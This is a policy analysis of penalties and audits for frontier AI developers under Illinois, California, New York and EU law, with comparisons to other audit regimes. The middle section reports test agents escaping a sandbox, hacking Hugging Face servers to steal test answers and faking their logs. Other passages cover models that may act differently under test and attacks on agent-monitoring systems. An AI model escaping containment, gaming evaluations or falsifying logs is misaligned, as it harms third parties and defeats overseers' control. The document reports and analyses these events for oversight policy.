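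The company must also give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Section 25 doesn't mention refusing access, so the attorney general would have to argue that an obstructed audit was not the audit the Act requires. The required audit covers only Section 10, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company met its Section 15 duty to report safety incidents.

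An invented example shows how these steps reduce the expected penalty. Say a company breaks its framework. There is a 50 percent chance that the auditor notices, an 80 percent chance that the redacted report makes the breach clear, a 25 percent chance that the attorney general sues, and an 80 percent chance that the court imposes the full $1 million. Multiplying these gives an 8 percent chance of the fine and an expected penalty of $80,000.

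From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to register with its emergency management agency. The agency can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information in its registration. This is the only penalty in the Act that the agency can impose without the attorney general going to court.

### The same fines without an audit

California and New York have similar laws but no audit requirement. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to comply. If a company voluntarily hired an auditor who found that the company had broken its framework, the attorney general could presumably use the finding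 as evidence.

California's legislators considered requiring audits twice. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's supporters dropped the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

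New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same maximum fines as Illinois's law. According to the law firm guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

| | Yearly independent audit | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
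| California, SB 53 | Not required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Not required, but the regulator can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

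The Commission can thus order a company to act on its findings and can fine the company for refusing. In Illinois, by contrast, a company can ignore its auditor's recommendations. But the European powers apply only to the Commission's own findings. A private auditor's report has no special status under the EU AI Act, although it could prompt the AI Office to investigate.

Withdrawing a model could cost a large company far more than a fine, but the Commission may hesitate to withdraw one that many people rely on, as with search engines. Delaying a new model that few customers have started to use would be easier.

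### Eight minutes of revenue

A November 2026 securities filing put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation about every eight minutes.

The EU's percentage cap is calculated from turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was a typical quarter, its 2025 turnover was about $5.6 billion, and 3 percent of that is $168 million.

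| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one day without registration | $1,000 | Half a second |
| Illinois, New York or California, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Illinois or New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, fixed amount | €15 million (about $17 million) | 2 hours |
| EU, 3% of estimated 2025 turnover | $168 million | 22 hours |
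| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 12 because Anthropic grew so quickly. If a company's turnover this year is *g* times last year's, then a cap of 3 percent of last year's turnover equals

3% / *g*

of this year's. For a company that isn't growing, *g* is 1 and the cap is the full 3 percent. For Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, *g* is about 12, so the cap is only 0.25 percent of current turnover.

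In competition cases, the Commission sets the cap using turnover from the year before its decision. If it does the same here, the cap on a fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover, and the third quarter alone would add $510 million to it. A slow investigation would therefore raise the maximum fine for a company that kept growing, but also give it longer to profit from the violation.

A fine deters only if it exceeds the gain from the violation divided by the chance of punishment. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a company with Anthropic's revenue release a model one day early, and that the model adds 1 percent to revenue. The extra day brings in $1.85 million, which is more than the company would lose under the $1 million cap even if punishment were certain. The profit from releasing early would be lower than the revenue, but a week's head start would bring in about $13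 million in revenue.

The state caps make more sense for paperwork. Publishing a document or filing an incident report costs a large company very little, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine could make it comply. An audit might cost less than the fine for skipping it. But the caps look far too low for duties that would delay a product or use scarce computing power, which are presumably the duties a company would most like to avoid.

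The maximum fine could depend on how courts count violations. If a company runs a model for 100 days without a safeguard that its framework promised, a court might treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If each day counted separately, the Illinois maximum would be $298 million. The Act sets a daily rate for registration but doesn't explain how to count breaches of a framework, so the answer may remain unclear until someone brings a case.

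### An incident that the new laws missed

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if the claim proved accurate. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies to follow a safety plan they chose themselves.

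A much more serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing experimental models on a set of cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

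OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. An official from California's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three state laws. The Institute for Law & AI explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception.

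The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied. The institute says it is "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable. A company could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report a similar incident.

Two outside AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack, but only because OpenAI let them. They could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had met its obligations.

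### California turns to older laws

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI. The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against dangers to the community.

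The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

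No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations.

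If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's cap on fines doesn't limit the cost of complying with such an order, which might be far more than $1 million. The deception claim also suggests how an audit could matter without a penalty of its own. If a company publicly promises strict oversight and an audit then finds that it has none, the audit report is useful evidence for the state. The Illinois Act leaves room for this by not limiting remedies under other laws.

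OpenAI had announced stricter safeguards in August, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access (Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The lawsuit can't have caused these changes, but legal pressure may have contributed, since the state announced its investigation around that time. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to act, because the agents had broken into its systems too.

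Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). That is a hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, but if a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total could reach $10 billion. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

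### First steps in Brussels

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most serious dangers, received extra questions about their duties to manage it. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of findings that a company would rather keep private.

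Before August the office had taken a very cooperative approach, according to Mätzler. The requests were a step up from that, but still near the bottom of an enforcement pyramid. Companies will learn more from what the office does when an answer is late or incomplete.

The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. That is a small team for evaluating some of the most complex products, but it has few companies to oversee. If a dozen developers fall under the heaviest duties, the unit has three people for each, whereas each offshore oil inspector in the Gulf of Mexico had 55 production facilities to cover. Expertise may be a bigger constraint than staff numbers, because the office competes with AI companies for the same specialists.

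### Proposals in Congress

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. Barmann notes that a comprehensive bill was before Congress in November with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

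- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

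Requiring approval before release would change the consequences of a bad finding the most. Under the state laws, a finding costs the company nothing until the attorney general acts. If a company needed permission to release a model, an unresolved finding could cost it sales every day until it fixed the problem, even if the regulator did nothing, so the company would have a reason to move quickly. But requiring approval would also make the regulator's mistakes and delays more damaging and put officials under heavy pressure to approve.

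Illinois will let a company follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own Act if the state finds the requirements equivalent, including the one for an independent audit. A company that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal standard violates Illinois law, so Illinois could enforce federal guidance that had no penalty of its own.

### The case for starting with small fines

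Some supporters of these laws see gathering evidence as the laws' main purpose for now. The Institute for Law & AI argues that observing real incidents can help settle political and factual disagreements while best practice is still developing. A committee analysis of an early version of SB 53 called it a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and didn't prescribe particular standards (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee).

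This is reasonable when nobody is sure which precautions work. A test that seems essential in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and a large fine for skipping it would make companies keep running it. Heavy fines would also give companies more reason to write vague frameworks and look for lenient auditors.

The first auditors will probably make mistakes too. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack audit experience. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, another law firm's guide, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that companies consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. Companies would be less willing to run one if every fault it found could bring an enormous fine.

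But this argument doesn't justify small fines for hiding evidence. Suppose that disclosing a serious incident would cost a company $50 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it loses the same $50 million and pays a fine as well. With a $1 million fine, silence costs $10.2 million on average, so the company saves nearly $40 million by saying nothing. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice. (These numbers are invented.)

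Illinois applies the same penalty cap to hiding an incident as to departing from a framework. The evidence-gathering argument better supports keeping fines small for departures that a company reports itself and imposing much larger ones for lying, concealing incidents or obstructing an auditor. Companies don't need settled technical standards to know how to avoid these three kinds of misconduct.

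Small fines are also easier to defend as a first step if legislators later raise them. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But higher fines would make little difference to cases like the Hugging Face attack unless legislators also widened the definition of incidents companies must report.

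## What have AI audits achieved where enforcement was weak or absent?

Illinois's first required audits are not due until 2028, but other AI audits have run for years, mostly with little threat of a penalty. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, researchers have publicly tested face-analysis products, and outside groups have reviewed safety claims by Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies often fixed specific faults that auditors pointed out. Examples of companies delaying a product or giving up something valuable because of an audit are much harder to find.

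### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

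The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face legal trouble under other laws.

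Few employers published an audit or a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

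Nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers in the students' sample broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other evidence, so two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it makes its hiring decisions. Some of the 373 may not have used such software, while others may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the audit somewhere hard to find.

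The compliance rate is therefore unknown. The 18 employers that posted audits would be 45 percent of those covered if the law applied to 40 of the 391, but 6 percent if it applied to 300.

Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day, which could add up to $547,500 in a year. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published. Posting a bad audit result could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more than the fine, so employers with bad results were probably better off not posting them.

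This also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 separate audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of impact ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring software may pass that test, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Gerchick and colleagues point out that missing data could also change the results. In an invented example, software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.7.

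### An audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. The 17 were only potential violations because the Comptroller's staff, like the department, had to work with a law that lets employers judge whether it applies to them. Still, the gap suggests that the department could have found far more cases without new powers.

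The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, told them to prepare for a stricter approach. But neither the department's promise nor the firm's forecast is evidence that more employers now comply.

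Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the software altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. They gave up a useful tool to avoid the audit requirement, not because an auditor had found a problem. Whether applicants benefited depends on who replaced the software, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to publish an audit of them.

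### Face-analysis software

The best evidence that an AI audit can work without a penalty comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a 2018 study, tested how often commercial software misjudged a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, whose products all did much worse on women with darker skin.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit, though no regulator had threatened to fine them over the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

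Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Both did much worse overall than the three that it had.

| Company not named in the first audit | Error rate overall | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos | 6.6% | 22.5% |

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, which may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Face analysis was also improving across the industry, and the named companies knew which test the researchers would probably use again. The audit still very likely had some effect, since the largest improvements were for the group it had highlighted.

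The results also suggest that embarrassing the audited companies had little effect on their competitors. Amazon and Kairos sold similar products and could read about the audited companies' failures, yet both still had high error rates. A fine on one American paper mill warned other mills about a regulator they shared, whereas Amazon could learn from the face-analysis audit only that researchers had tested other companies.

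This success may not be repeated at frontier AI companies. The researchers could test the products from outside, without anyone's permission, and express the problem as a number that any customer could understand. Fixing the problem also gave the companies a better product to sell, so the cost of complying was low and may even have been negative, and a little bad publicity could have been enough to prompt a fix. A frontier developer with weak safeguards, however, may have to hold back a model that customers want to buy, and outsiders usually need the company's help to discover the weakness.

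### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act backs its audits with much stronger penalties. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the act requires very large online platforms to have their compliance audited. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their auditors must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

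Any audit opinion that isn't fully positive comes with recommendations. The platform then has a month to adopt a written report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe anything else it has done about the problem. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's Digital Services Act.

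A duty to respond to auditors' recommendations is a real improvement on Illinois, which won't require AI companies to respond. But a platform can meet the duty by giving a good explanation for changing nothing. If it promises changes, it reports on its own progress, and outsiders may have to wait for the next year's audit to check. It is also hard to credit an audit with a change when the Commission is investigating the platform over the same duties.

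The Commission got TikTok to withdraw a feature without an audit. In April 2024 TikTok was offering people in France and Spain rewards for watching videos on an app called TikTok Lite. The Commission opened an investigation into whether this was addictive and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok gave up this way of attracting users because the Commission was about to act. It suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, also followed the Commission's own investigation.

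### Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviews of frontier developers have not carried a comparable threat. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. No law required Anthropic to act on METR's criticisms.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its August 2026 report, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They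 gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because the review was embarrassing. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, since the reviewer may want to be invited back.

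The review also came too late to affect the models it covered. Anthropic's report described the risk as of July 15, and METR published its review on October 20. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Timing was a problem in March too, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found weak reasoning in several places and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. Anthropic sent METR a revised report during the review. But the model had already been on sale for weeks, and METR said that its confidence in its conclusion depended partly on the absence of major incidents or dramatic new capabilities in that time. Because such evidence exists only after release, a review that relies on it can't decide whether to release the model.

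In May, METR reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research, and concluded that it didn't adequately support the claim that the risk was very low, even allowing for the changes Anthropic planned to make (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic was evidently willing to revise its reports in response to criticism. Such revisions could be valuable if better analysis leads to better decisions later, but revising a document is far easier than withholding a model.

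### A threshold that may have been crossed

METR got much more information for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low. But it said they could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

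Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

Access mattered here, because someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they were important to its findings.

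The finding still had no automatic consequence. Anthropic had written the threshold and collected most of the evidence, and it could decide how to respond to METR's disagreement. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. Some revision is sensible as companies learn to measure these risks, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to an earlier standard.

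In October, Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. This was a real concession, because control over bad news is valuable to a company. But it wasn't a response to an audit finding. The leaders of frontier AI companies had called for embedded evaluators in September, as part of a proposal to control the pace of AI development.

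### What OpenAI adopted, and what it didn't

A smaller review at OpenAI shows more clearly which recommendations a company accepts. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to retrain it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
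|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| More information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. Of the six recommendations METR considered urgent, it judged that OpenAI had fully adopted five. For example, OpenAI fixed a biology test that had overstated what models could do, then reran it on every model.

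The remaining urgent recommendation was to set out clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a level of ability it considers dangerous. OpenAI said it used a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks but didn't disclose them. Publishing them would have taken almost no money or staff time, but it would have let outsiders tell when a model had crossed them. Money and staff time alone therefore don't explain which recommendations OpenAI adopted. It was more willing to improve its tests than to give outsiders a standard to judge it by.

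Another reason the adoption rate was high is that OpenAI had told reviewers to suggest only things it could do within 14 business days. METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model, so METR could not have recommended a delay. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

When there is no penalty, outside reviewers may help most with security testing. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, from a test it ran with Redwood Research. Companies have their own reasons to fix such vulnerabilities, much as the face-analysis companies had reasons to fix their software.

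### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week check of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

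These pilots had produced no public findings by early December, so they can be compared with the earlier reviews only on their terms.

| Review | Finding | Company's control over publication | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, October 2025 | 17 ways to improve the tests of one model | OpenAI had to approve the text | Adopted eight or nine |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | Risk probably low, but the evidence was inadequate to rule out misalignment | Anthropic could veto or redact | Allowed publication without redactions |
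| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a threshold | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | Allowed publication |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | None yet | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Granted access within an agreed scope |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research did win the right to disclose publicly the limits it worked under, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow check as proof of safety.

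Better access and freer publication improve detection, but they don't give the company a reason to act on a finding when doing so is expensive. Before the pilots began, Apollo Research similarly warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing AI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

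A company can give a finding consequences by promising in advance how it will respond. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. As long as the company meant to keep that promise, a finding that its safeguards were inadequate could have cost it far more than any fine under the new state laws.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this in November when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

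There is a reasonable case for dropping such a promise. A company that stops alone loses customers and influence, while its competitors carry on and may be less careful. If rivals cancelled out half the benefit of a pause, as happened with state fines for water pollution, the company would still bear all of its losses.

But the promise would only matter when it was hard to keep. If a company can withdraw a commitment under competitive pressure, auditors and the public should assume that it might withdraw the next one too. Once the company has withdrawn a commitment, an auditor also has no breach to report.

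California's SB 53 took effect the month before Anthropic's decision and gives companies a reason to promise less, but its fines are probably too small to have influenced the decision.

Under a joint commitment, no company would have to stop alone, which may be why the companies' leaders presented their September proposal as a plan for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators could check whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit. The companies would still have to agree on the limit and on what would happen to any company that exceeded it.

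## Can customers, investors, buyers and insurers punish what an audit finds?

Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, and the company could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. A company has less freedom when a customer, investor or insurer sets the terms. In finance, clothing and nuclear power, these outsiders have sometimes made a bad finding cost a firm far more than a fine would, but they have done much less about harm to other people.

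### Measuring a reputational penalty

A reputational penalty is the loss a firm suffers because customers, investors, staff or partners treat it worse, over and above its legal costs. Economists estimate it from share prices, since a price should fall by about as much as investors expect the news to cost the firm. They first remove the part of the change that the wider market explains. If a bank's shares normally move in line with the market, and they fall 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, the news accounts for the other 2 percent. The rest is subtraction:

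reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − compensation and other legal costs

This method counts all of the remaining loss as reputational, including any profit the firm loses by giving up the forbidden practice. It also requires knowing when investors heard the news, which in the United States often comes out in stages, as it did with Facebook's $5 billion fine.

British financial regulators used to avoid this problem unintentionally. They normally said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investors almost never brought private lawsuits. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines the 40 of 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked, and did not coincide with other company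 news.

Over the three days around the announcement, these companies lost an average of 1.68 percent of their market value. Fines accounted for 0.15 percentage points of that and compensation for 0.12, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. The reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, and about five times the fine and compensation together.

### Customers punish harm to themselves

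The average differs greatly between two kinds of misconduct. In 26 cases the victims were the company's own customers or investors, such as people it had mis-sold mortgage products to. In the other 14 they were outsiders, as when a bank had weak controls against money laundering. The table adds American data on environmental violations, where the victims are also mostly outsiders.

| Misconduct | Fall in market value | Fines and other legal costs | Reputational loss |
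|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance, customers or investors harmed | 2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| UK finance, outsiders harmed | None detected | 0.19% | None detected |
| US environmental violations, 1980–2000 | 0.62% | 2.26% | None detected |

On the first row's figures, a company worth £10 billion would lose £262 million, of which only £31 million would be fines and compensation. If it had harmed outsiders instead, it would have been fined £19 million and investors would have barely reacted.

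*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies in the United States lost significant market value after breaking environmental laws, but that the legal penalties were large enough to explain the loss. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, the sample contained 478 violations, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when an allegation was first reported. The summary also reports that in the 148 cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average bill for clean-up or compliance was $93.6 million.

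Legal costs came to more than the whole fall in value, which looks odd. One likely reason is that the newspaper first reported some cases when the company settled, and investors may already have known about them by then. Without those cases, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss, but that share could easily be due to chance.

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the research, explains why customers might not care when a company pollutes. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms fishermen downstream. The fishermen can't stop buying from the company, because they never did. Its customers could, but they have little reason to, because their metal parts are as good as before. Fraud is different, because cheated customers take their business elsewhere. Karpoff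 and Lott (1993) found that lost reputation made up more than 90 percent of what companies lost after defrauding the people they dealt with.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. A penalty was plausible, because some customers dislike buying from a polluter, and a company that falsifies its pollution records might also falsify its quality tests. A town may refuse to host a new incinerator run by a company with a bad record. Social media and the growth of sustainable investing, which came after the 2005 sample ended, might have strengthened these pressures. The 2019 paper also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the value of the companies that paid them. So polluters' main deterrent had weakened, and reputation had not made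 up for it.

Armour and his co-authors concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. British fines were slightly higher in those cases, but not nearly enough to match the punishment that customers and investors imposed in the other cases.

### Is it the finding or the fine?

In the British data, the reputational loss was not related to the size of the fine. If investors had used the fine to judge how bad the misconduct was, larger fines should have brought larger reputational losses. Investors seem to have reacted to the description of what the company had done. An audit report contains roughly the same information, so this result is encouraging for audits without penalties.

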